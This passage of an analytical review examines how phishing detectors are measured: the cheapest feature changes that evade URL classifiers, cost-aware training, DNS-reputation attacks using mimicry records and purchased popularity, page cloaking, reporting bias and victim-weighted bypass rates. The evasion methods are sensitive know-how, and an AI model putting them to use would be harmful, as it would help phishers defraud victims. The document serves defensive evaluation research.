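| Surface | Where the page's links lead, where its form sends data, its security certificate | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Intermediate | Length of domain registration, presence in Google's index | 3 | 3 | 6 |
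| Infrastructure | Domain age, DNS record, web traffic | 4 | 4 | 8 |

Allagan and colleagues also used a strict version of this price list, in which the attacker cannot raise any infrastructure feature to +1.

#### Finding the cheapest evasion

Their program finds the minimal evasion cost with uniform-cost search. It keeps a list of altered versions of the site, always tests the lowest-cost untested one, and adds every version that is one change away from it. The first version to pass has the minimal cost, because every version still on the list has an equal or higher cost.

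Here is a small invented example with three features. The detector calculates

score = 2 × links + 2 × certificate + domain age

and flags the site unless the score is positive. The site starts with links at −1, certificate at 0 and domain age at −1. The search tests these versions:

| Total cost | Changes | Score | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | −3 | Flagged |
| 1 | Links to 0 | −1 | Flagged |
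| 1 | Certificate to +1 | −1 | Flagged |
| 2 | Links to +1 | +1 | Passes |

The minimal evasion cost is 2. Raising links to 0 and the certificate to +1 would also evade the detector at a cost of 2. The search never tests a change in domain age, because any such change has a cost of at least 4.

With all 30 features, the search took a median of 0.3 seconds per site. It stopped at a total cost of 18, so "impossible" to get through in this study means that a site had no successful evasion within that budget.

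### Similar costs for four classifiers

Allagan and colleagues trained four classifiers on three quarters of the data and tested them on the rest. They then calculated evasion costs for 300 phishing sites that all four had caught, so all four survival curves had the same denominator.

| Classifier | Accuracy | Detection rate | Median evasion cost | Middle half of costs | Share of edits on three features |
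|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 92.7% | 90.0% | 2 | 1 to 2 | 96% |
| Random forest | 95.0% | 91.3% | 2 | 2 to 3 | 84% |
| Gradient-boosted trees | 95.3% | 93.2% | 2 | 2 to 2 | 89% |
| XGBoost (another boosted-tree method) | 96.5% | 95.3% | 2 | 2 to 3 | 82% |

On ordinary data, the most accurate classifier made less than half as many errors as the least accurate one, but the median evasion cost was 2 for both. For gradient-boosted trees, *S* was 0.22 at a budget of 2 and 0.02 at a budget of 4, which correspond to bypass rates of 78% and 98%. Either rate would be correct if reported alone, but the curve also shows that an attacker gains little from a budget above 4.

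The classifiers differ more than their identical medians suggest. Costs are whole numbers, so the median is 2 whenever fewer than half of the sites have a cost of 1 and more than half have a cost of 1 or 2. *S*(2) could then be anything from 0 to just under 50%. It ranged from 22% to 28% among the classifiers for which Allagan and colleagues give exact values.

The classifiers also had different false-alarm rates, because all four used a threshold of 0.5. Judging from their accuracies and detection rates, they flagged between about 2% and 5% of legitimate sites. A browser that allowed far fewer false alarms would need a higher threshold, which could only make evasion easier.

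The evasions that used the least budget mostly changed the same few features. For gradient-boosted trees, 89% of the edits changed the page's certificate, the destinations of its links or the destination of its form. A developer can use this share, called the robustness concentration index, to decide which features to protect or replace first, although blocking those changes may only lead the attacker to make others that need slightly more budget.

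The exact search assumes the attacker can get as many verdicts as needed. Allagan and colleagues also tried a simpler, greedy search with a limited number of queries. For gradient-boosted trees, *S*(2) rose from 0.22 to 0.23 with 500 queries and to 0.30 with 50, the largest increase for that number of queries on the full feature set. A limit of 50 queries per site would therefore stop few of these attackers.

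#### When some evasions become impossible

Allagan and colleagues also trained the classifiers on smaller feature sets. One had eight features, mostly about infrastructure, but included the certificate. Accuracy fell to between 86.9% and 90.4%, and the median cost was still 2. Almost all of the cheapest evasions began by improving the certificate.

Under the strict price list, an attacker could no longer get 17–19% of the sites past the three tree-based classifiers with these eight features. The median stayed at 2 because Allagan and colleagues calculate it only over the sites that an attacker can get through. It would still be 2 if a defence made 90% of sites impossible to get through and left the rest at 2, so a report of the median should also give the share of impossible sites.

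The strict price list had no such effect on the full feature set, where other cheap changes were available. It also made no sites impossible for the logistic regression with eight features. The type of classifier therefore mattered here, which is hard to reconcile with the abstract's conclusion that robustness depends on "feature economics rather than model complexity".

Another result for the eight features needs checking. For one unit, an attacker can get 28% of sites through under the ordinary price list and 15% under the strict one. These shares should be equal for the same classifier and the same sites, because the two lists differ only in changes that cost at least four units. The figures may come from different classifiers, since their table doesn't name one.

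#### Reducing the curve to one number

The feature robustness index summarises the whole curve as its average height up to the maximum budget:

FRI = (1/*B*<sub>max</sub>) × ∫ *S*(*B*) d*B*, from 0 to *B*<sub>max</sub>

An index of 1 means that no attack within the maximum budget succeeds. Unlike the median, the index includes the impossible cases. However, two very different curves can have the same average, and the index depends on *B*<sub>max</sub>. If every attack succeeds once the budget reaches 2, the index is 0.11 with a maximum budget of 18 and 0.5 with a maximum of 4.

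The published values also conflict with this definition. Every change uses at least one unit of the budget, so *S* is 1 for all budgets below 1, and the index must be at least 1/18, or about 0.056. Allagan and colleagues report values from 0.042 to 0.049 for a set of seven surface features. Their survival figures are a safer basis for comparison than the index.

### What the cost floor proves

Allagan and colleagues explain the similar medians with a result they call the cost floor. Let *c* be the price of the cheapest possible change. Let α be the share of caught sites that an attacker can get through with one change at that price. The proof is short:

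1. For each site in this share, at least one successful evasion costs *c*.
2. The minimal evasion cost is the lowest cost of any successful evasion, so for these sites it is at most *c*.
3. At least a share α of all caught sites therefore have a minimal cost of *c* or less, which means that *S*(*c*) is at most 1 − α.
4. If α is at least one half, the median cost is at most *c*.

The proof is correct, but it doesn't support the abstract's stronger claim that no classifier can raise the corresponding part of the curve unless the features or prices change, because α depends on the classifier. A detector that flags every site has an α of zero, since no change will get anything through. Its false alarms would make it useless, but the proposition doesn't take false alarms into account. A less extreme classifier might rely less on cheap features and have a smaller α at an acceptable false-alarm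 rate.

The proposition also doesn't explain the median of 2, which was measured on these four classifiers. On the full feature set, *c* was 1 and α was 31%, so the proposition guarantees only that *S*(1) is at most 69%.

There is direct evidence that training can make a detector harder to evade without changing its features. In *Cost-Aware Robust Tree Ensembles for Security Applications*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2019) trained detectors for spam URLs on Twitter using 25 features of the posts, redirects and servers. They rated the attacker's cost of changing each feature as negligible, low, medium or high. The training algorithm then chose the rules that worked best against an attacker who moved each feature by an amount that depended on its rating.

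They measured the cheapest evasion with an exact search. On their scale, moving a feature in the cheapest class across its whole range costs 1:

| Training | Average evasion cost | Accuracy | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.010 | 99.38% | 0.89% |
| Cost-aware, smaller assumed changes | 0.099 | 98.24% | 2.05% |
| Cost-aware, larger assumed changes | 0.106 | 96.54% | 4.09% |

The last row shows a 10.6-fold increase in evasion cost, but the row above it shows nearly as large an increase with half the false alarms. Both measures got worse when the assumed changes were larger still. At the largest of these settings, the evasion cost was 0.034 and the false-alarm rate was 9.62%.

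Part of the improvement may come from differences other than the training method. The cost-aware detectors flagged more harmless URLs, and a detector that flags more URLs tends to be harder to evade. They also had more and deeper trees (150, compared with 30 for the ordinary detector). A fairer test would use the same number of trees and set each detector's threshold to give the same false-alarm rate. Even so, the results are consistent with the proof and show why a developer shouldn't treat α as fixed.

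### How far to trust the prices

A survival curve is only as reliable as its list of changes and the costs assigned to them. Allagan and colleagues assumed these costs rather than measuring what each change costs a phisher. When they tested how much this mattered, multiplying all costs by random factors between 0.8 and 1.2 left the median at 2, but doubling the cost of surface changes raised it to 4.

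When they multiplied surface prices by four, the median rose to 8, and the attacks still concentrated on links, certificates and forms. At those prices, raising a surface feature from −1 to +1 cost more than doing the same for an intermediate feature, and as much as for an infrastructure one. So the attacks must have concentrated on these features partly because the classifiers relied on them, not only because they were cheap.

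Allagan and colleagues' classification of the certificate as a surface feature is especially doubtful. They classify it this way because anyone can install a free certificate in a day. But according to *Using network structure and community detection to discover important website features* (2022), the feature counts as legitimate in this dataset only if the certificate comes from a trusted issuer and is more than a year old, so a new certificate would not qualify. When Allagan and colleagues moved the certificate to the intermediate price group, the median for the eight-feature set rose from 2 to 3. The median for the full set stayed at 2, so that result is less sensitive to the mistake.

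The dataset description in *PhishingWebsites* (Mohammad, McCluskey and Thabtah, 2016) lists three values for eight of the 30 features and two for the other 22, so the search can set many features to a "neutral" value that no website in the data has. This probably has little effect on the main results, because the three most-edited features all have three values. It matters more under the strict price list, where neutral is the best value an infrastructure feature can reach. Domain age and the DNS record have only two values each, so a search limited to the listed values might find more sites that cannot bypass the detector.

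The dataset, *Phishing Websites* (Mohammad and McCluskey, 2012), also dates from a time when few phishing sites had certificates, and it lacks newer signals such as the page's visual similarity to a known brand. It describes websites as well as their addresses, and a detector that reads only the URL's text would not have any of the three most-edited features. A curve for such a detector needs its own price list. Changing the path or subdomain is free, so many caught URLs might get through at a budget of zero, while a new domain costs about $12, the median price for URLBUG's names.

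Allagan and colleagues count slow changes heavily against the attacker's budget, on the grounds that half of phishing campaigns last less than 21 hours. But that figure covers only the campaign itself, and a patient attacker can prepare a domain for weeks before using it.

Their attacker also cannot add anything that looks legitimate. Allowing additions could only lower the evasion costs, and Yuan and colleagues' tests with hidden page content suggest that the reduction could be large. Allagan and colleagues therefore call their attacker a lower bound on what real ones can do. This would be true if a phisher could make every change in the search at its stated cost, but the certificate shows that a phisher cannot always do so.

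The best check is to make the changes on a real site. *CaFA* (2025) presents an attack that accounts for cost and feasibility, and examines 11 phishing pages from PhishTank. For one page, it used the altered feature values to guide edits to the page itself. One addition was placed inside a JavaScript function that never runs, so visitors would not notice it. A tester could edit real pages in this way for a sample of the cheapest evasions and record the time and money each one takes.

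### Features that are costly to fake

If easily faked features make a detector easy to evade, an obvious defence is to use only features that are hard to fake. Hajaj, Hason and colleagues (2020) tried this for malicious domains in *Less is More*. They started with nine common features, including the length of the domain name and the number of server addresses, and tested how easily an attacker could manipulate each one. Reducing the nine features to four raised the F1 score from 92.92% to 95.81%, so in this case making the detector more robust did not seem to worsen its detection performance.

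That may be too optimistic, because their 5,345 harmless URLs came from a list of the million most popular websites, and many harmless domains are much less popular. A detector can do well on such data by learning to recognise popular sites. An F1 score also doesn't show how many harmless domains the detector flags.

In *Practical Attacks Against DNS Reputation Systems*, Galloway, Karakolios and colleagues (2024) included less popular domains from a business directory and found a much less favourable trade-off. DNS translates domain names into server addresses. A DNS reputation system scores a domain by evidence such as its age, its popularity and the other domains that share its servers. Much of this evidence appears costly to fake. The researchers built such a system with 43 features and attacked it using 200 malicious domains that it had caught.

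In one attack, called mimicry, the attacker adds DNS records that point the malicious domain to the servers of well-known sites as well as to the attacker's own. In another, the attacker looks up the domain thousands of times through a virtual private network (VPN), which makes the lookups appear to come from many different users. This raises the domain's position in public lists of popular sites. The results depended on both money and time:

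| Attack | Money | Time | Domains that got through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mimicry | $0 | Less than a day | 10% |
| Mimicry and a two-year registration | $15 | Less than a day | 60% |
| Mimicry and a place in the top million | $10 | Less than 10 days | 92% |
| Mimicry and a place in the top 500,000 | $10 | Less than two weeks | 100% |

These prices assume that the attacker has already registered the domain for a year. A survival curve over money alone would hide how much time matters. With $10, an attacker gets 10% of domains through in a day but all of them in two weeks. Drawing a separate curve over money for each deadline would be clearer.

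The table also shows why testers should try changes together. Mimicry alone got 10% of domains through, and a place in the top million alone got 2% through, but together they got 92% through. Each change raised a domain's score, but usually not enough to cross the threshold alone.

Simply adding up prices can also give the wrong cost for a whole campaign. The attacker pays for a longer registration on every domain, but one $10 VPN subscription may serve several, in which case the cost per domain falls as the campaign grows.

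These results cast doubt on some of the prices in the website study. Allagan and colleagues class web traffic as an infrastructure feature, and their strict price list does not let an attacker make it look fully legitimate. But Galloway and colleagues reached the top 500,000 of a widely used popularity list within 14 days with a $10 subscription. The two studies measure popularity differently, but attackers may still be able to cheaply fake a signal that takes legitimate sites years to earn.

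#### Removing the features that attackers can fake

Galloway and colleagues then retrained their system without one group of features at a time:

| Features removed | Detection rate | False-alarm rate | Success with a place in the top million | Success with a place in the top 500,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.12% | 1.33% | 2% | 100% |
| Popularity | 94.66% | 7.01% | 0% | 0% |
| Registration | 97.91% | 9.09% | 100% | 100% |

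Removing the popularity features stopped the popularity attacks completely, but it also made the system miss six times as many ordinary malicious domains and raise five times as many false alarms. Removing the registration features made evasion easier, because a place in the top million was then enough to get every domain through. The retrained system probably relied more on popularity because it had less other evidence. A developer who removes a feature should therefore recalculate the whole survival curve, since the attacker's cheapest route may have changed.

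#### A test on a commercial system

The researchers also attacked a security company's reputation system. They report that an attacker could evade it for $15 per domain in about a day, or for $10 in total in about two weeks. The abstract gives a success rate of 100%, but the results list only eight trials, which used different combinations of changes. Even if all eight had been independent trials of the same attack, eight successes would be compatible with a true success rate of 69%.

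The company's system collected domains by running malicious programs and recording which domains they looked up. Galloway and colleagues found that it missed a domain if the program used an encrypted lookup. Malware could therefore evade detection for free, without changing any of the features they had priced, and a survival curve based only on changes to those features would have overestimated the minimum cost of evasion. A phisher has less control over the lookup, because the victim's browser makes it.

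## Relating a laboratory rate to bypasses and harm in the field

A security team wants to know its detector's field bypass rate, the share of malicious URLs reaching its users that the detector labels harmless. Laboratory tests don't measure this rate because their URLs come from a program, a public collection or a few known attackers. The field rate is also hard to measure directly because nobody has a complete list of the malicious URLs that reached users.

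### URLs that nobody reports

A phishing URL usually enters a collection because a detector flagged it or a person reported it. If a URL gets past the detector and nobody reports it, it is missing from both the number of bypasses and the total. Suppose 1,000 phishing URLs reach a company. The detector sends every URL it flags to a shared collection, and users report one in ten of those it misses:

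| | All phishing URLs | URLs in the collection |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 800 | 800 |
| Passed | 200 | 20 |
| Total | 1,000 | 820 |
| Bypass rate | 20% | 2.4% |

In general,

measured rate = *b* × *r*<sub>p</sub> ÷ [*b* × *r*<sub>p</sub> + (1 − *b*) × *r*<sub>f</sub>]

where *b* is the true bypass rate, *r*<sub>p</sub> is the share of passed URLs that enter the collection, and *r*<sub>f</sub> is the share of flagged URLs that do. For bypass rates between 0 and 100%, the measured rate is correct only if these two shares are equal. The bias can also go the other way. If a mail filter silently deletes what it catches and the collection holds only messages that users forward, every URL in it will have bypassed the filter.

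Checking a random sample of passed URLs by hand would avoid this bias, but phishing is too rare for a small sample to work. In Microsoft's browser data, about one URL in 50,000 was phishing. At that rate, a detector that misses 10% of phishing leaves about one phishing URL in every 500,000 that it passes. A random sample of 10,000 passed URLs has a 98% chance of containing none.

A change in reporting can also look like a change in phishing. APWG's *Phishing Activity Trends Report, 2nd Quarter 2026* (2026) counts 81,710 phishing email campaigns reported in the third quarter of 2025, 35,583 in the first quarter of 2026 and 83,951 in the second. APWG warns that mail systems sometimes stop users from forwarding phishing messages to it, so lost reports may explain part of the low first-quarter count.

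Reporting phishing URLs also changes the detectors. Saha Roy and Nilizadeh checked phishing URLs against browser protection, reported the ones it had missed, and monitored them for up to a week. Google Safe Browsing's miss rate for pages that use scripts to evade detection fell from 65% to 27%, though some of that improvement might have happened without the reports. A tester who takes URLs from a reporting service and runs them a week later may measure a miss rate close to 27%, even though it was 65% for the first visitors.

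Some URLs are labelled late or never. *PhishLumos*, a system that looks for other URLs belonging to the same attack, found 77,391 URLs that were not in its original data. Of these, 80.5% were later flagged by at least one VirusTotal engine. The other 15,000 or so could be phishing that every engine missed or harmless URLs that the system wrongly included. A tester can allow for late labels by saving the detector's verdict when each URL arrives and scoring it weeks later, but this doesn't help with URLs that never get a label.

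### Blocks that come after the victims

A detector may block a URL only after most victims have opened it. Oest, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Sunrise to Sunset*, measured this delay with a large financial company that phishers often imitate. Many phishing pages load images or scripts from the real company's website, or send victims there after stealing their details. So the company's servers receive requests that reveal visits to the phishing page.

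The researchers collected a year of these requests, up to September 2019, and matched them with URLs in two phishing feeds, one from APWG and one from the company. They removed legitimate pages and identified automated visits. The data covered 404,628 phishing URLs. Cookies allowed the company to recognise some visitors as customers and check their accounts for later fraud. The average attack went as follows:

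| Event | Time since the first victim's visit |
|---|---|
| First visit by someone other than a victim, probably the attacker testing the page | 1 hour before |
| A phishing feed lists the URL | 9 hours after |
| Browser warnings approach their full effect | 16 hours after |
| Last victim's visit | 21 hours after |

About 63% of the victims arrived before a feed listed the URL. (The paper's introduction gives 37.73% as the share that arrived afterwards, so one of the two figures must be off by about half a percentage point.) Browser warnings then reduced the attack's success to 72% of its earlier level after one hour, 44% after two hours and less than 10% after about seven.

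These averages cover only attacks that eventually appeared in a feed, and an attack that no feed ever listed might have lasted much longer. The method also picked up only 39.1% of the known phishing host names that imitated the company, because the other pages loaded nothing from the company's servers.

Whether a late block counts as a bypass depends on the metric. *A Large-Scale Analysis of Phishing Websites Hosted on Free Web Hosting Domains* (2022) counts a URL as covered if a blocklist detects it, or its host removes it, within a week. Skybakmoen and Phatak (2021), in *Q2 2021 Web Browsers vs. Phishing*, a test by the organisation CyberRatings, instead tried each URL every six hours and calculated the share of tries that the browser blocked. Suppose a URL receives its first victim at hour 0 and its last at hour 21, and a browser starts blocking it at hour 9:

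| Metric | Result for this URL |
|---|---|
| Blocked when the first victim arrives? | No, so it counts as a bypass |
| Blocked within a week? | Yes, so it counts as caught |
| Share of checks blocked, at hours 0, 6, 12 and 18 | 2 of 4, or 50% |
| Share of victims who arrive before the block | About 63%, if visits follow the average pattern |

Newer studies measure delay from different starting points. *Registration, Detection, and Deregistration* (2025) gives a median detection time of 42.4 days for domains on APWG's blocklist, but this includes the time between a domain's registration and the attack, which could be years if the attacker hacked an existing site. Lee, Lim and colleagues (2025), in *7 Days Later*, checked 286,237 phishing URLs every 30 minutes to measure how long the sites survived after detection. This leaves out the hours before detection, when most of the victims in Oest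 and colleagues' study arrived.

We therefore can't tell from these studies whether the nine-hour delay has shortened. Chrome's move to real-time checks in 2024 should reduce only the time between a URL's listing and the browser's warning.

### Pages that hide from scanners

Many detectors and tests depend on software being able to open the phishing page, but attackers often use cloaking to hide it from scanners. Oest and colleagues examined some phishing sites closely, and all of them filtered visitors by details such as their internet address. Some presented a CAPTCHA, a puzzle to keep out automated software. Others created a separate path for each visitor's address, so a scanner that followed a reported link would not reach the phishing page. Several showed a false notice that the host had suspended the site.

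*PhishLumos* measured how much hidden pages affect three detectors that depend on page content. ChatPhishDetector gives the page to a language model, while Phishpedia and VisualPhishNet look for logos or a familiar appearance. The test covered 103 phishing campaigns, and scanners could retrieve the phishing content for only 18 of them:

| Detector | Missed when scanners could read the page | Missed when they could not |
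|---|---|---|
| ChatPhishDetector | 0 of 18 (0%) | 56 of 85 (66%) |
| Phishpedia | 3 of 18 (17%) | 84 of 85 (99%) |
| VisualPhishNet | 6 of 18 (33%) | 85 of 85 (100%) |

Phishpedia's bypass rate was 84% over all 103 campaigns, but it would be 17% if a tester discarded every page that failed to load. A tester might discard those pages because a broken page is useless for testing a detector that reads pages, and because the tester may not know whether the attacker is hiding the page or has abandoned it. In about 38% of the 85 campaigns, the page was inaccessible or blocked the scanner, and some of those pages may simply have been offline.

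A detector that reads only the URL's text does not have this problem, but redirects can cause another. Oest and colleagues matched phishing emails to the pages they led to, and only 3.99% of the matched emails contained the page's own URL. The rest linked to a different address that redirected the victim to the page. A mail filter that doesn't follow redirects checks only the address in the email, so a bypass rate measured on the final addresses may not apply to it.

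The final addresses also differed from those in many laboratory tests. Only 27.90% had a deceptive domain, and 28.70% contained nothing deceptive. URLBUG's lookalike domains therefore represent a minority of the addresses in this study.

### Counting campaigns instead of URLs

Phishers often run many URLs at once, so a team may care more about stopping the whole campaign than any one URL. A campaign-level rate needs its own definition of success, since a detector might catch one, most or all of a campaign's URLs. URLs from the same campaign are also not independent evidence of the detector's robustness.

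*PhishLumos* starts from a single suspicious URL. Language-model agents look up the servers, certificates and domains connected to it, then write several rules for finding related URLs. They test each rule on a small sample of the URLs it finds and keep the best one. In one case, a rule based on a server's address and the "forbidden" error it returned to scanners found 65 more URLs.

The researchers measured coverage, the share of a campaign's known URLs that match the rules. Across the 103 campaigns (6,020 URLs), median coverage was 100% and mean coverage was 93.0%. The mean fell to 56.1% when the agents could not move from a hidden page to the infrastructure behind it.

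Mean coverage gives every campaign the same weight. If a system covers all 10 URLs in one campaign and half of the 1,000 in another, its mean coverage is 75%, but it misses 49.5% of all the URLs. Coverage also leaves out any URL that nobody has linked to its campaign.

The system's agents started from 1,000 harmless URLs and produced a rule for one of them, a false-alarm rate of 0.1% (95% interval about 0.02% to 0.6%). This rate doesn't measure how many harmless URLs a rule would block once a company used it. The researchers found no top-ranking websites among the URLs that their rules had matched, but this check would not reveal less popular sites that were blocked.

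The paper also reports that the system identified campaigns a median of eight days before experts verified them. But the system's language model dates from April 2025 and the latest URLs from March 2025, so the researchers must have calculated this lead from old records. The calculation is fair only if the system ignored every record created after the date of each supposed warning.

In a six-month field study, the system produced rules for 322 of 600 starting URLs (53.7%), according to The Brighter Side of News' *New anti-phishing system finds scam networks by mapping domains, IPs, and certificates*. In the laboratory, it had produced a rule for every campaign. The field study's rules led to 192,407 more URLs, 92.0% of which were later flagged by at least one VirusTotal engine. That percentage does not cover the 278 starting URLs for which the system found no rule.

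The failures were mainly due to a lack of shared infrastructure. The laboratory data consisted of campaigns the researchers had already identified, while a URL in the field may have no detectable connection to any other. The researchers also chose difficult starting URLs, so 53.7% may be too low for phishing in general.

### What product tests count as a block

Independent laboratories test finished products on live phishing URLs, which brings them closer to the field. Their block rates still depend on how they count. In the CyberRatings test, Skybakmoen and Phatak used 996 URLs over 20 days in May 2021 and published enough detail to compare three measures:

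| Browser | URLs blocked at the first check | URLs blocked by the end of the test | Share of all checks blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft Edge | 93.5% | 95.4% | 92.3% |
| Google Chrome | 92.4% | 93.2% | 84.6% |
| Mozilla Firefox | 88.7% | 90.6% | 83.2% |

Edge led Chrome by 1.1 percentage points at the first check and by 7.7 points over all checks. The last column gives more weight to URLs that stay online, because a URL that lasts 20 days counts 80 times and one that disappears within six hours counts once. Chrome's lower figure could mean that the URLs it missed stayed online about two and a half times as long as the others, or that Chrome stopped blocking some URLs it had blocked earlier.

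The test began with 26,976 unchecked URLs. Engineers removed those that failed validation, as well as sites that had gone offline or no longer delivered phishing, so the test may have excluded pages that concealed their phishing content from the laboratory. Timing also began only when the testers found a URL, which could already have had victims by then.

AV-Comparatives' *Anti-Phishing Comparative Test* (2025) is more recent but gives less detail. The laboratory tested 15 products on 250 phishing URLs and 250 harmless ones in November 2025, with support from at least three vendors. The report gives one block rate per product and refers readers to the laboratory's website for its methods. The report itself doesn't define a block or state how soon after discovery the testers tried each URL. They ran the antivirus and VPN products in Chrome with Safe Browsing turned off, so Avast's 95% block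 rate doesn't include any protection from Safe Browsing. A customer who left it on might be better protected.

In one AV-Comparatives round, Chrome blocked 41% of the URLs and Firefox 74%. This gap is surprising because Firefox relies mainly on Google's Safe Browsing, which Chrome also uses. Google objected to a test by the consumer organisation Which? on the same grounds, arguing that browsers with the same technology were unlikely to differ much. Two months later, Chrome blocked 72% in AV-Comparatives' next round, according to Clubic's *MIcrosoft Edge laisse passer 30% des URL malveillantes* (2026). With 250 independent URLs, each rate has a margin of error of about 6 points, so chance alone would not explain the jump. The mix of URLs, the browser or the test conditions may have changed.

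Smaller changes in these tests often mean little. TechRadar's *NordVPN scores a podium finish in anti-phishing tests among top antivirus providers* (2026) describes a fall from 94% to 92% between two rounds as a slight downward trend, but with 250 URLs in each round, the difference is five URLs.

Vendors also publish rates from their own customers. In June, Palmer (2026), in *Cybersecurity Software Fails to Detect Fifth of Brower-Based Phishing Attacks*, reported that a fifth of phishing attacks on business browsers went undetected. The figure comes from Menlo Security's *2026 State of Browser Security Threat Report* (2026) and covers customers' browser sessions from January to March. Menlo sells browser security, so it benefits if other defences look weak.

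Menlo claims less than the headline does, saying only that "legacy URL filtering" failed to detect one in five of the phishing links that users clicked. Users could not click links that a mail filter had already removed, so the miss rate for all the phishing links sent to those companies could be much lower. If Menlo's product also decided which links were phishing, the figure omits phishing links that the product missed and includes its false alarms.

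### Weighting bypasses by victims

Counting clicked links comes closer to measuring harm than counting URLs, because a few attacks receive most of the visits. Oest and colleagues grouped URLs by domain and found that the largest 10% of attacks accounted for 89.13% of visits by recognised customers. The largest attack lasted 259 days and received 145,306 of these visits, although the feeds listed only 41 of its URLs. Another attack received 49,627 of these visits in one day.

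A victim-weighted bypass rate takes this into account:

victim-weighted rate = Σ *v*ᵢ × *m*ᵢ ÷ Σ *v*ᵢ

Here *v*ᵢ is the number of people who open URL *i*, and *m*ᵢ is the share of them who do so before the detector blocks it. If the detector never blocks the URL, *m*ᵢ is 1.

Suppose 100 phishing URLs receive 1,000 visitors, with 91 visitors to each of 10 busy URLs and one visitor to each of the other 90. Three detectors have these results:

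| Detector | What happens | URLs never blocked | Visitors exposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Misses 10 quiet URLs | 10% | 10 (1%) |
| B | Misses 5 busy and 5 quiet URLs | 10% | 460 (46%) |
| C | Blocks every URL, but only after 63% of the visitors to the busy ones have arrived | 0% | About 573 (57%) |

A and B have the same bypass rate, but B exposes 46 times as many people. C exposes even more, although a test that allowed a week for each block would give it a perfect score. (The calculation assumes that C blocks the quiet URLs before anyone opens them.)

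Oest and colleagues found that 7.42% of recognised customers who visited a phishing page later had a fraudulent transaction. At that rate, about one visitor exposed by A would suffer fraud, compared with about 34 for B and 43 for C. The 7.42% excludes fraud at other companies, and the true share will vary between attacks. DeepPhish's separate measure of credential theft would be more useful here than its bypass rate.

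Victim weights are hard to obtain before an attack ends. If a mail filter removes a link, nobody learns how many people would have opened it. A browser company can count attempted visits, including those that end in a warning, but an outside tester usually cannot.

Weighting also makes the rate less precise, because a few busy URLs largely determine the result. The weighted rate is roughly as uncertain as an unweighted rate from (Σ *v*ᵢ)² ÷ Σ *v*ᵢ² independent URLs. The effective number of URLs, as this quantity is called, is about 12 in this example. Adding hundreds of quiet URLs would barely reduce the uncertainty, so the tester would need data on more of the large attacks.
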